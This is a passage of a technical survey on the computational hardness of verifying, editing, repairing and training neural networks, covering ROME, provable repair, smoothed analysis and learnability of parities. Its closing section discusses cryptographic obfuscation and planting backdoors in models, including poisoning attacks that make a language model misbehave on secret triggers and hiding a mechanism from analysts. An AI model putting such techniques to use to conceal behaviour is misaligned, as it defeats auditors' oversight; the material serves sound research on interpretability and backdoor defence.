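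Narrowing the ranges doesn't make the problem easier in general. For any fixed c, it stays ∃ℝ-complete for a network with P weights even if no weight can move by more than 1/Pᶜ. Every weight stored on an analog chip is slightly off, and an engineer cannot escape the worst case by tightening the tolerance. Verifiers that are always right typically treat the weights as constants and solve problems that combine linear inequalities with yes/no choices. Wurm concludes that no polynomial-size encoding of this kind can handle uncertain weights unless ∃ℝ = NP.

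The construction also shows that continuous repair is ∃ℝ-hard, whether or not the stronger conjecture is true. Its input can only be 1, so "for some input" and "for every input" mean the same thing, and each hard instance is a repair problem with a budget large enough to change every uncertain weight.

The example also shows why rounding matters. On a grid of tenths, the nearest weights are 1.6 and 0.6, whose product is 0.96. No grid of fractions, however fine, contains an exact solution, because the only solution is irrational. If B allowed the product to be off by 0.05, the rounded weights would be acceptable. Repair tools often search over continuous weights and round the result, and Wurm recommends stating which of the two problems a tool solves.

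The proof requires a weight that the network uses in two places. Convolutional layers in image classifiers reuse their weights. The complexity is open for networks that use each weight only once, with a separate range for each. It is also open when only one weight in the network is uncertain.

### The connection with training

Training resembles a repair in which every weight may change and the network must be correct on a finite list of examples instead of a whole region of inputs. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1992 that training is NP-complete even for a network of three threshold units, nodes that output one of two values.

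For ReLU networks the difficulty can go beyond NP. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that training is ∃ℝ-complete for a special architecture with some connections missing. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, extended the result to ordinary networks with two inputs, one hidden layer and two outputs. The best possible weights may have no short exact description. Wurm's theorem shows that the same complexity arises from products of weights and activations in networks without non-linear units, which helps to locate the cause.

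Training can be hard even when the data has few dimensions. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Deciding whether such a network can fit a list of examples with zero error is NP-hard even with two inputs.

Their proof uses stripes across the plane on which the output is 1, with sloping sides where it falls to 0. Froese and Hertrich call such a stripe a levee, and building one takes four ReLU units:

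ReLU(t + 2) − ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t − 1) + ReLU(t − 2),

where t measures the distance from the stripe's centre line. At t = 0 the formula gives 2 − 1 = 1, at t = 1.5 it gives 3.5 − 2.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and from t = 2 onwards it gives 0. A cluster of data points forces four units to form a stripe through a chosen centre at one of a few permitted angles. The angle acts as a discrete choice, and the reduction uses these choices to encode a logic puzzle in which exactly one of the three variables in each clause must be true.

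The result holds for zero error, so accepting an error within a constant factor of the minimum doesn't make the problem easier, because any multiple of zero is zero. The best exact algorithm that Froese and Hertrich cite takes about 2ᵏ · nᵈᵏ steps for k hidden units, n examples and d inputs, ignoring a polynomial factor. With 10 units, 1,000 examples and two inputs, that is about 10⁶³ steps.

These theorems have little bearing on the training developers do. A network with at least as many hidden units as examples can always fit the examples exactly if no two contradict each other, so the hard cases all have fewer units than examples. Developers also accept a low error without proof that it is the lowest possible. An editor has the further advantage of starting with a network that already gives mostly acceptable answers. The hardness of training does rule out a guarantee that an efficient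 procedure can always remove a fact by retraining without it and end with the best weights the architecture allows.

### Editing one fact with a formula

Some edits need only linear algebra. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one weight matrix W in a language model.

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit by experiment. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they added noise to the name of a subject such as the Space Needle, then restored single activations to their original values. Apart from activations just before the answer, restoring those in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name was most effective at recovering the correct answer. They therefore treat a matrix W in one of these layers as a memory. The activations that represent the subject form a *key*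 k, and the product Wk is a *value* that represents what the model recalls about the subject.

To place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME gives its key a new value v. The new matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk) uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k.

The matrix C is the sum of xxᵀ over the keys x already stored, and ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text. If W had the smallest possible total squared error on the stored keys and values, then W′ has the smallest error on them among all matrices that send k to v. *Rank-one* means that the added term is the product of one column and one row.

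In a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key is its own value, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then u = (1, 0), v − Wk = (−1, 1), and the new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

The edit succeeds and leaves the value for (0, 1) unchanged, but it makes an unrequested change to the value for (1, 1). No other formula could avoid this, because the key (1, 1) is the sum of the other two keys, so any matrix must map it to the sum of their values. Changing one of those values while keeping the other fixed therefore changes the value for (1, 1).

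The matrix C determines which keys keep their values after the edit. If the stored keys are (1, 0) and (1, 1), C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and u becomes (1, −1). The same edit then gives a matrix that swaps the two coordinates. This matrix still sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the value for (1, 1) stays the same, but the value for (0, 1) changes to (1, 0).

The value for a key x changes by (uᵀx)/(uᵀk) times the change made for k. Only keys with uᵀx = 0 keep their values exactly, and in a space of d dimensions these keys form a subspace of d − 1 dimensions. Experiments are needed to determine how much this disturbs a language model's answers.

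The formula covers only the last step of ROME. The editor gets k by averaging activations over several texts that end with the subject's name, then has to use numerical optimisation to search for a v that makes "Paris" likely while keeping the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the old ones. Solving for W′ is fast and exact, but no theorem guarantees that the chosen v will have the intended effect in a prompt the editor did not try.

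### Repair by linear programming

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, give a guarantee about the final output on a list of inputs. For positive inputs, their running example is the network

N(x) = −ReLU(a·x) + ReLU(b·x − 1), with a = b = 1.

It outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The editor wants an output between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second.

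As long as every unit keeps its current on/off state at these two points, the outputs are −0.5a and −1.5a + 1.5b − 1. Both are linear in the weights, so linear programming finds the smallest total change, a = 1.6 and b ≈ 2.13, which makes the outputs −0.8 and −0.2.

This edit fails in an ordinary network because each weight both affects which units are on and scales their output. The second unit switches on at x = 1/b, so raising b moves that point from 1 to about 0.47. The unit is then on at x = 0.5, where the output is about −0.73, outside the permitted range.

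Sotoudeh and Thakur's *decoupled network* has two sets of weights. The old weights decide which units are on, and the new weights compute the values. The output then depends linearly on the new weights of any single layer, so a linear program can impose the desired outputs on every listed input. In polynomial time, it either finds the smallest change to that layer's new weights that works or proves that none does. Changing two layers at once would again multiply unknowns together. For an ordinary network, according to Sotoudeh and Thakur, even single-layer repair is NP-hard, although repairing the last layer is easy if it is linear.

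The guarantee covers only the listed points. In the example, the repair changes the output at x = 2 from −1 to about 0.07. Near x = 1, where the original network outputs −1, the repaired one outputs almost −1.6 just below x = 1 and about −0.47 just above it. This happens because the second unit still switches on at x = 1, but its value there is no longer near 0. A decoupled network's output can therefore jump, which never happens in an ordinary ReLU network. Sotoudeh and Thakur minimise the change in the weights to help preserve the network's other behaviour, but this doesn't limit how far other outputs can move.

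The method also extends from points to whole regions. Suppose the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The network's output follows one straight line from 0.5 to 1 and another from 1 to 1.5, and a straight line stays within the range if its two ends do. Checking four values is therefore enough, at 0.5, on either side of 1, and at 1.5. Lowering the weight a to 0.8 gives −0.4, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.7, so changing one weight repairs the network for infinitely many inputs.

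The amount of computation this needs depends on the number of linear pieces in the region, which can grow exponentially with the number of units. Sotoudeh and Thakur compute the pieces for regions of one or two dimensions, such as all the images between a clear photograph of a digit and a foggy one. The resulting guarantee is useful, but it falls far short of covering every possible foggy image.

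The difficulty also depends on how the size of a change is measured. Linear programming can minimise the sum of the changes or the largest single change. Wurm's budget counts how many weights change, and minimising that number is NP-hard even for one linear unit and a list of inputs. The changes must satisfy one linear equation for each listed input, and finding the solution with the fewest nonzero entries is the sparse coding problem that Natarajan proved hard. Requiring grid values can also make the problem hard. The earlier example with the target of 75 is trivial if the four weights may take any value from 0 to 1, and the problem becomes hard in general only when each weight must be exactly 0 or 1.

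### When a changed fact has consequences

An edit that places the Space Needle in Paris implies that it is also in France and that Paris has one more landmark. A list of corrected inputs does not supply these consequences. Meng and colleagues note that their edits work in one direction, so getting from the city to the landmark requires a separate edit.

Logicians study a related problem called *belief revision*. They ask how to revise a set of statements when a new one contradicts it, giving up as little as possible. Suppose the set contains "the Space Needle is in the United States" and "Paris is in France", along with the rule that a building is in the same country as its city. The new statement puts the Space Needle in Paris. Logic allows someone who accepts it and keeps the rule to give up either of the two old statements, although only giving up the first seems sensible.

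If new information shows that at least one statement in each of 20 separate pairs is false, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, revisions that give up just one statement from each pair. A cautious reasoner accepts a conclusion only if it follows under every such revision. Refuting a conclusion requires presenting a revision under which it fails and showing that the revision gave up no more than necessary. Checking that second condition can itself be a co-NP problem. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob showed in 1992 that, for most of the revision rules then under discussion, deciding whether a conclusion follows is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

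*Theory patching* starts from examples instead of a new statement. *Tractability of Theory Patching* (Argamon-Engelson and Koppel, 1998) considers a set of rules, some parts of which an expert has marked as possibly wrong. The task is to revise only the marked parts so that the rules classify every example correctly. If every part could be revised, the task would be trivial, because one could replace the rules with new ones that fit the examples.

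One example defines a cup as something upright, liftable and open. An object is liftable if it is light and graspable, and graspable if it has a handle or if it is small, ceramic and dry. The expert doubts the rule about handles and the condition "ceramic". If a small, dry plastic object without a handle should count as a cup, deleting "ceramic" repairs the theory. If the object has no handle and isn't small, no permitted revision can make the theory classify it as a cup.

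Theory patching is NP-complete when the reviser may delete the marked parts. The proof turns each variable of a formula into a condition that the reviser can keep or delete. Keeping the condition makes the variable false and deleting it makes it true, so a successful patch gives a satisfying assignment.

The hard cases all involve parts whose revision can change the result in either direction. In the cup theory, deleting a condition can only make the theory accept more objects, and deleting a rule can only make it accept fewer. The reviser can therefore test an example on the most permissive and the strictest versions of the theory, and if both give the same answer, no revision can change it. Argamon-Engelson and Koppel use this test in a polynomial-time patching algorithm for all theories in which each marked part works in only one direction, provided that the reviser may add whatever exceptions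 are needed. In a theory without negation, every marked part works in only one direction.

None of this applies to a neural network unless the editor requires its answers to be consistent with each other. A network does not derive its answers from a list of statements, and nothing in its construction forces them to agree. After an edit, it can give the Space Needle's city as Paris and its country as the United States, which is enough for an editor who only wanted to change the city.

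The logical results do apply if the edited network must answer every question as a consistent reasoner would. If P ≠ NP, no efficient procedure can build a network from an arbitrary set of statements, insert an arbitrary new one and always get the consequences right under any of the revision rules that Eiter and Gottlob classified as Π₂ᵖ-complete. Such a procedure would solve a Π₂ᵖ-complete problem efficiently. People do not meet this standard, and it is too strict even for an unedited network, because deciding whether a statement follows from an arbitrary set of others is co-NP-complete.

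An editor can set a weaker requirement by naming only the consequences that matter, such as the country and the currency. Each named question adds an input to the list, and linear programming can search for a single-layer change that satisfies the whole list. Drawing up the list still takes logical reasoning, which includes choosing what to give up when several revisions are equally small.

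## Whether the hardness survives in small, noisy or trained networks

The hard networks in these proofs encode formulas, graphs or lists of numbers. Nobody trains a network to do that, so trained networks might be much easier to analyse. Theorists can prove little about trained networks directly, but they have checked whether the problems stay hard when a network has few inputs or when random noise disturbs its weights. They have also worked out which functions training can and can't produce.

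### Networks with few inputs

A network with few inputs has far fewer on/off patterns than its number of units suggests. If it has d inputs and h hidden layers of n units each, it is linear on each of at most about nʰᵈ regions. An analyst can list the regions and solve a linear program in each. For one hidden layer of 1,000 units, the bound is about a million regions with two inputs, a billion with three and 10³⁰ with ten, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable patterns.

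Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, asked whether a better method could remove d from the exponent of n, which would make verification fixed-parameter tractable in d. They studied *positivity*, the question of whether a network's output ever exceeds 0. For networks with one hidden layer, they proved that positivity is W[1]-hard with d as the parameter, so no such method exists if FPT ≠ W[1].

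Like the circuit proofs, this one is based on the problem of finding people who all know each other, but the number of inputs has to stay small however many people there are. Suppose three committees each send one delegate, and the three delegates must all know each other. The network has one input per committee, whose value identifies the delegate. In an example with two members per committee, the members are numbered 1 and 2, 4 and 8, and 13 and 21. No two pairs of these numbers have the same sum, so a sum of 6 can only come from members 2 and 4.

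Three ReLU units make a narrow spike of height 1 at each member's number. For member 2 the spike is

8·ReLU(x − 1.875) − 16·ReLU(x − 2) + 8·ReLU(x − 2.125).

Each pair of acquainted members from different committees gets a similar spike where the two committees' inputs add up to the sum of the pair's numbers. The network outputs the sum of all the spikes. If members 2, 4 and 13 all know each other, the input (2, 4, 13) triggers three member spikes and three pair spikes, so the output is 6.

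The output exceeds 5 only if all six spikes are nonzero. A member spike extends only ⅛ to either side of its number, so each input must be close to some member's number. The sum of two such inputs is then within ¼ of the two members' sum, and a pair spike is nonzero there only if those members know each other. After subtracting 5 from the output, the network is therefore positive for some input exactly when three suitable delegates exist. The network has three inputs no matter how many members each committee has.

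Froese and colleagues derive a lower bound on the time the problem needs from the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It states that no algorithm solves satisfiability with three literals per clause and n variables in 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ steps, where o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm decides positivity for networks of size N in f(d) · Nᵒ⁽ᵈ⁾ steps, whatever the function f. A better method could still reduce the exponent from d to d/10, which would matter a great deal in practice, but the exponent has to grow in proportion to d. In that sense, listing the regions is close to the best possible method.

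Depth can make a network hard to analyze even when it has a single input. The expression 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it ten times, each time to the previous output, takes 20 units and gives a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. Froese and colleagues show that positivity is NP-hard for networks with one input and any number of layers, and that under standard conjectures no algorithm can confine the exponential growth in running time to the number of layers. For a fixed number of hidden layers h, positivity is W[h]-hard in the number of inputs, so each extra layer moves the problem to a class that theorists believe is harder.

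A zonotope, the shape named in the title, is made by adding line segments together. Checking whether one zonotope fits inside another is useful in robotics and control. If the segments run from the origin to points a₁, a₂ and so on, the zonotope's extent in direction x is the sum of the terms ReLU(aᵢ·x). So one zonotope fits inside another exactly when the first sum minus the second is never positive. That difference is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so the hardness of checking whether such a network's output is ever positive also applies to checking whether one zonotope fits inside another.

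Some questions get easier when a network has few input variables. Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives the same output for two different inputs takes at most (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial number of steps, where d is the number of input variables, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable. This advantage disappears with more hidden layers. The circuit questions also stay hard in shallow networks, as the acquaintance networks showed.

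In these theorems, dimension means the number of inputs to the network. People who call data low-dimensional usually mean that it lies near a surface with few dimensions, even if each example has many values. Researchers often assume this of real photographs, which have thousands of pixels. If someone could describe that surface with ten coordinates, the problem would shrink from thousands of inputs to ten, but 10³⁰ regions would still be far too many to list.

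### Only realistic inputs

Restricting a question to realistic inputs does not necessarily make it easier. One way to make this restriction precise is to add a second model, a detector, that decides which inputs count as realistic. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that if either the classifier or the detector is a multi-layer perceptron, the question is as hard as it is for multi-layer perceptrons, at least for explanation problems whose difficulty lies in the polynomial hierarchy.

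The restriction can therefore make an easy problem hard. Suppose the bank decides with a single unit, for which the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find by ranking the applicant's answers. Now suppose the bank only needs the reason to hold for realistic applicants, and uses a neural network to recognise them. That network could encode a logical formula and accept only applicants whose answers satisfy it. Even checking whether any realistic applicant exists would then require solving satisfiability.

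This is again a worst-case result, so we can infer little from it about a detector trained on real applications. It does show that restricting the analysis to realistic inputs simplifies the problem only if those inputs have a simple description.

### Noise on the weights

Perhaps the hard networks are hard only because of their exact weights, and the slightest change would make them easy. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed *smoothed analysis* to study this possibility in algorithms generally. In smoothed analysis, an adversary picks the worst instance, random noise changes every number in it slightly, and the algorithm only has to be fast on average over the noise. The simplex method for linear programs takes exponential time on some contrived inputs but polynomial time under smoothed analysis, which helps explain why it works well in practice.

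Exact verification of ReLU networks, by contrast, remains hard when the parameters are noisy, according to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026). The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, and it affects every weight and bias in a network whose original weights lie between −1 and 1. The result assumes that NP is not contained in BPP.

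The network again encodes a formula whose clauses have three literals each, this time with four ReLU units per clause. Each input z lies between 0 and 1, and a literal has the value z or 1 − z. Three of the units compute ReLU(value − ½), one for each literal, and the output adds ⅔ of each result. The fourth unit computes ReLU(average of the three values − ⅓), and the output subtracts this. When the inputs are all 0s and 1s, the first three units add t/3 for a clause with t true literals. The fourth subtracts (t − 1)/3 if t is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. A satisfied clause therefore contributes ⅓ regardless of t, and a false one contributes 0.

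As with Wurm's network, rounding the inputs to 0s and 1s never lowers the output. The maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses any setting can satisfy.

With an ordinary reduction, noise would ruin this. A setting might satisfy 999 of the 1,000 clauses in an unsatisfiable formula, making the maximum 333 instead of 333⅓. A verifier would have to detect that difference of ⅓ in a network with up to 14,000 noisy parameters. Soltanalian instead starts from a theorem Johan Håstad published in 2001. It implies that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every setting leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false.

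For 1,000 clauses, the maximum output is now either 333⅓ or at most 300. A threshold halfway between them, about 316.7, leaves a margin of about 16.7 on each side. Soltanalian bounds the effect of each parameter's noise on the output and adds up the bounds as if all the noise shifted the output in the same direction. With the stated noise, that total averages less than 9. For m clauses, the margin is m/60 and the total averages less than m/100, so the margin is larger than the average total for any number of clauses.

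The total is also rarely far from its average, because it is a sum of many independent terms. Soltanalian proves that, with m clauses, the noisy network is on the same side of the threshold as the original with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). For 1,000 clauses, the chance of a changed answer is below 1 in 10⁵⁴.

To get from there to a hardness theorem, suppose that someone has a verifier that is always right and takes polynomial time on average over the noise, whatever network the adversary starts from. Anyone could then solve Håstad's problem as follows:

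1. Turn the formula into the four-units-per-clause network.
2. Add the random noise to its weights on purpose.
3. Run the verifier, and stop it if it takes more than 100 times its average running time.

The verifier runs out of time in at most 1% of cases, and imperfect random numbers spoil at most another 1%. The noise changes the answer in fewer than 0.04% of cases, because the construction copies small formulas until they have at least 64 clauses. This randomized procedure would be right far more than two-thirds of the time, which would put every problem in NP into BPP.

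A small experiment illustrates why the growing margin matters. Soltanalian combined up to 128 copies of an eight-clause network and recorded how much noise the bound could tolerate in half of the trials. The tolerable noise stayed at about 0.0011 when the margin grew with the number of copies, but fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when only one copy had an unavoidable false clause.

The theorem adds noise only to connections that exist in the original network, and each hidden unit has at most three of them. In a fully connected layer, noise would also create small weights between every hidden unit and every input. The same worst-case bound on the total disturbance would then grow with the number of clauses times the number of variables, and would exceed the margin for all but tiny formulas. The proof as it stands therefore does not cover fully connected layers. The problem could still be hard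 there, since the bound assumes that disturbances combine in the worst possible way.

The source is a single-author technical report, and its author acknowledges substantial use of language models to explore the proof and draft the text. The argument is short enough to follow and its main steps are standard, but it still needs independent review.

Soltanalian says that the theorem implies nothing about typical trained networks, because the adversary still chooses the network and the noise only perturbs it. Verification could still be easy under some conditions, and Soltanalian's list includes a fixed number of inputs, monotonicity, few units that switch between on and off, and safety margins produced by training. The theorem does rule out noisy weights as an explanation for why trained networks might be easy to verify.

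### What gradient descent can learn

Training is more likely than noise to give networks structure that makes these problems easier. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on examples, can't learn some simple functions in any reasonable number of steps. If the functions that the hard networks compute are among them, developers may never encounter those networks.

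A fast process can produce something that is slow to analyse. Multiplying two primes is fast, for example, and so are the programs that turn formulas into hard networks. An argument that trained networks avoid this hardness therefore has to use something more specific about gradient descent than the fact that it runs in feasible time.

*Parities* are the standard example of what it can't learn. Each input is a list of n values, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the values in some hidden subset of positions. If the subset is {1, 4, 7}, the label is x₁·x₄·x₇. The subset is easy to find with linear algebra. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, and a little more than n random examples are usually enough to solve for the subset.

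Gradient descent fails to learn parities because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. A gradient, averaged over the data, measures whether small changes to the network would make it agree more closely with the labels. For a random parity, almost no change improves agreement noticeably, and even slight noise hides the improvement that remains. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that for large enough n, a polynomial-size network trained on the full average gradient fails if it takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, which is about 10³⁰ for n = 1,000. The result holds for any initial weights and requires noise with a variance of only 2^(−n/10).

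The result belongs to a line of work that began with Michael Kearns's *statistical query* model of 1998. In that model, a learner can ask for averages over the data, such as how often x₁ equals the label, but never sees individual examples. Each answer has a small error. Parities are hard for every such learner.

By contrast, Abbe and Sandon proved that stochastic gradient descent using one example at a time can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, if it starts from a specially built network. Parts of this network serve as memory and processor, so that each training step carries out part of some other learning algorithm. The initial network doesn't depend on the function to be learned, but nobody starts training from anything like it in practice.

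Developers usually train on batches of examples, somewhere between these extremes. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that what such training can learn depends on how the batch size b compares with the precision ρ to which the computer rounds gradients. If b is below 1/(8ρ), suitably built networks can again imitate any learner that uses examples. If b grows faster than log(n)/ρ², training can do no more than statistical queries allow. For ρ = 1/1,024, the first result covers batches of fewer than 128 examples, while the second applies only to batches well above a million. The theory does not settle what training can do with batch sizes in between.

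Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, studied the random initial weights that developers use in practice. The distribution of these weights is the same for every input position, so shuffling the positions in the same way in every training example doesn't change how likely training is to succeed. A method that learns one parity over half the inputs would therefore learn all parities of that size, and they are too different from one another for gradient descent to learn.

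They turned this into an exact description for fully connected networks and inputs of 1s and −1s, all equally likely. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities. Noisy gradient descent can learn something about a function, meaning that it does noticeably better than always predicting 0, only if one of the larger weights in that sum is on a parity over very few inputs or over nearly all of them. One hidden layer is enough for functions that meet this condition, and adding layers does not make any others learnable in this sense.

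The result for stochastic gradient descent relies on the cryptographic assumption that finding the hidden subset of inputs that determines a parity is hard when some of the labels are wrong. If this assumption holds, a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights can't learn the sum of its inputs modulo 8 from noisy labels in polynomial time.

| Result | Training | Initial weights | Data | Outcome |
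|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbe and Sandon | One example at a time | Specially built | Any that some efficient algorithm can learn from | Learns as well as that algorithm |
| Abbe and Sandon | Full gradient, slight noise | Any | Uniform inputs, random parity | Barely better than guessing |
| Abbe and colleagues | Batches, rounded gradients | Specially built for the positive result | Any | Depends on batch size and precision |
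| Abbe and Boix-Adserà | Full gradient, slight noise | Random | Uniform inputs of 1 and −1 | Learns only if low-order or nearly full parities contribute |
| Abbe and Boix-Adserà | One example at a time | Gaussian | Uniform inputs of 1 and −1, noisy labels | Fails on the sum modulo 8, if noisy parities are hard |

### Why these limits do not settle the matter

The limits on learning would support the objection if the functions that training can't learn were the ones behind the hard networks. A simple calculation suggests otherwise. Write "true" as 1 and "false" as −1. The clause "a or b or c" then has the value

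1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)/8,

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Multiplying this out gives a constant and products of at most three variables. The number of clauses that a setting satisfies is a sum of such expressions, so it consists entirely of parities over three inputs or fewer.

By Abbe and Boix-Adserà's description, an ordinary network can start to learn this kind of function. The formula networks compute this same function on yes/no inputs, and finding its maximum is as hard as satisfiability. Gradient descent can therefore have difficulty learning parities but still easily learn functions whose maximum is NP-hard to find.

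That doesn't prove that trained networks are hard to verify. A network can beat a trivial prediction and still be inaccurate, and even one that gets the count right on nearly every setting could be wrong on the rare settings that satisfy the whole formula. Verification concerns the network's own maximum, which might then be at a different input and easier to find.

The learning theorems leave a more basic gap for reading and editing, because they describe which functions training can reach, while the difficulty of finding a circuit or a small edit depends on the weights. In the circuit proofs, one hard network only copies a single bit and another always outputs 1. Training can learn both functions easily. The trained weights would presumably be quite unlike those in the proofs, but the learning theorems don't establish this or show that the trained weights would be easy to analyse.

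The theorems on ordinary initialisation and the parity result also assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely. Text and photographs don't meet this assumption, and a function that is impossible to learn from uniform data may be learnable when some inputs are far more common than others.

### What would decide the dispute

Adolfi and colleagues doubt that training makes circuits easy to find. In an earlier talk, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (2023), Adolfi and van Rooij made the stronger claim that an "irreducible computational hardness remains" when many other obstacles to understanding a network's circuits are gone, and that approximation doesn't avoid it. But the proofs behind this claim are about the general task, so they can't show that the hardness is irreducible for trained networks.

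The argument that trained networks have helpful structure, on the other hand, mostly shows that such structure is possible. Soltanalian's list of favourable conditions describes what it might look like but doesn't include evidence that training creates it. Neither side has a theorem about networks trained in the ordinary way on realistic data, and examples of a method failing or succeeding on a particular network can't replace one.

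The most convincing evidence for helpful structure would be a measurable quantity that controls how much computation analysis takes and stays small as trained networks grow. For verification, a natural candidate is the number of *unstable* units, which are on for some of the inputs under consideration and off for others. The other units behave linearly on those inputs, so verifying a network with q unstable units takes at most 2^q linear programs. That is about a million programs if 20 units out of 10,000 are unstable, and about 10⁶⁰ if 200 are.

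Whether this method scales depends on how q grows with the size of the network. Even if only 2% of the units are unstable, the method still takes exponential time if that share stays constant as networks get larger. The number of unstable units may also depend on the range of inputs a question covers. Few may be unstable around a single photograph, while nearly all of them could be over all possible images. Training might then make local questions easy and leave global ones as hard as before.

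Circuits are difficult to measure exactly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained networks with two inputs and two hidden layers to compute logic gates, then counted the circuits that reproduced each gate perfectly. Even at this size there were too many candidates to check them all, so the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components. Complete counts in tiny networks can show whether training produces many small circuits or few, but they can't show how much more computation it would take to find one in a network a million times larger.

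Evidence for hardness would be easier to collect but harder to interpret. Researchers could train networks of increasing size on one task and record how long an exact solver takes to analyse each one. They would need to compare these with other networks of the same size, such as ones with random weights, ones that encode formulas, and trained ones with the weights shuffled within each layer. If the solver were much faster on the trained networks than on the shuffled ones, training would have left structure that it can use. If it were equally slow on both, that would count against helpful structure, but only for that solver, since a better one might use structure that this one misses.

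A proof of hardness would have to show that ordinary training on some natural kind of data often produces networks that no efficient method can analyse. It would need an assumption about random instances, because NP-hardness alone would not be enough. Abbe and Boix-Adserà's theorem on stochastic gradient descent uses such an assumption to show limits on what ordinary training learns, but nobody has yet proved a similar result about analysing the trained network.

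## Limits that rest on cryptographic assumptions

Cryptographers have spent decades working out how to create hard problems deliberately. Some of their methods can also make a neural network hard to analyze, without relying on training to have that effect.

### Hard problems on demand

NP-hardness alone is little help to a maker who wants to hide something in a network, because the hard instances may be rare. The maker needs a fast random procedure that almost always produces a hard instance, preferably one whose answer the maker already knows.

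*One-way functions* provide this. A function f is one-way if a computer can evaluate it quickly but no efficient algorithm can reverse it. More precisely, when someone picks x at random and reveals only f(x), every efficient algorithm has a negligible chance of finding any input that f maps to that value. Negligible means smaller than 1/nᶜ for every constant c, once the length n of x is large enough. A well-known candidate is multiplying two large random primes, as in the earlier example of a layer that stores only their product.

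If P = NP, there are no one-way functions, because for any function f that is easy to compute, an input x that gives the output y is a short certificate that anyone can check by computing f(x). Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist if P ≠ NP. A proof of P ≠ NP would therefore not establish that any cipher is secure, and the theorems below that assume one-way functions would still be conditional.

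### Programs that nobody can read

Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can obfuscate every program so well that its text is no more useful to an analyst than a sealed box that runs the program on request. Their counterexample is, roughly, a program that contains a password, a reply and a secret message. If the input is the password, it outputs the reply. If the input is the text of another program, it runs that program on the password and prints the secret message if the reply comes back. An analyst with only the sealed box would have to guess the password, but one who has the program's text, however scrambled, can feed it to the program as input and read the message.

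That program is contrived, so the theorem doesn't rule out obfuscating most useful programs. Research has since concentrated on a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which requires that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two circuits that have the same size and compute the same function. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to achieve this under assumptions that cryptographers had already studied at length. One of these is that systems of linear equations are hard to solve when some of the equations contain errors.

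With the ReLU units for AND and NOT, a simple program can translate an obfuscated circuit into a network gate by gate. The translation reveals nothing new, because anyone who has the obfuscated circuit could do it themselves. Suppose a bank's supplier has two circuits that make the same decision about every loan applicant, but only one of them also computes the applicant's religion. After obfuscation and translation, no efficient analyst can tell which circuit the bank's network came from. Circuit discovery and probing therefore can't recover the original mechanism, although the bank can still learn about the decisions by running test cases.

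*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) points out that an obfuscated program does not look like the output of a natural training algorithm, so the bank may at least notice that something is odd.

The guarantee of cryptographic obfuscation covers only programs that an obfuscator produces. Gradient descent is not an obfuscator, so nothing follows directly for networks that developers train without wanting to hide anything. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscated program they use in their proofs. They find it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in some looser sense, but no theorem covers that.

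Training also limits what an attacker can hide. Suppose an attacker wants a language model to misbehave on exactly those inputs for which a cipher with a secret key outputs 1, and can influence the model only through the labels on its training examples. If this worked, training could efficiently learn the cipher from examples, which is impossible for a secure cipher. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a general version of this argument, which requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both attacker and defender could learn a trigger that depended on one secret position, but neither did better than chance when the key made the trigger cryptographically hard to learn.

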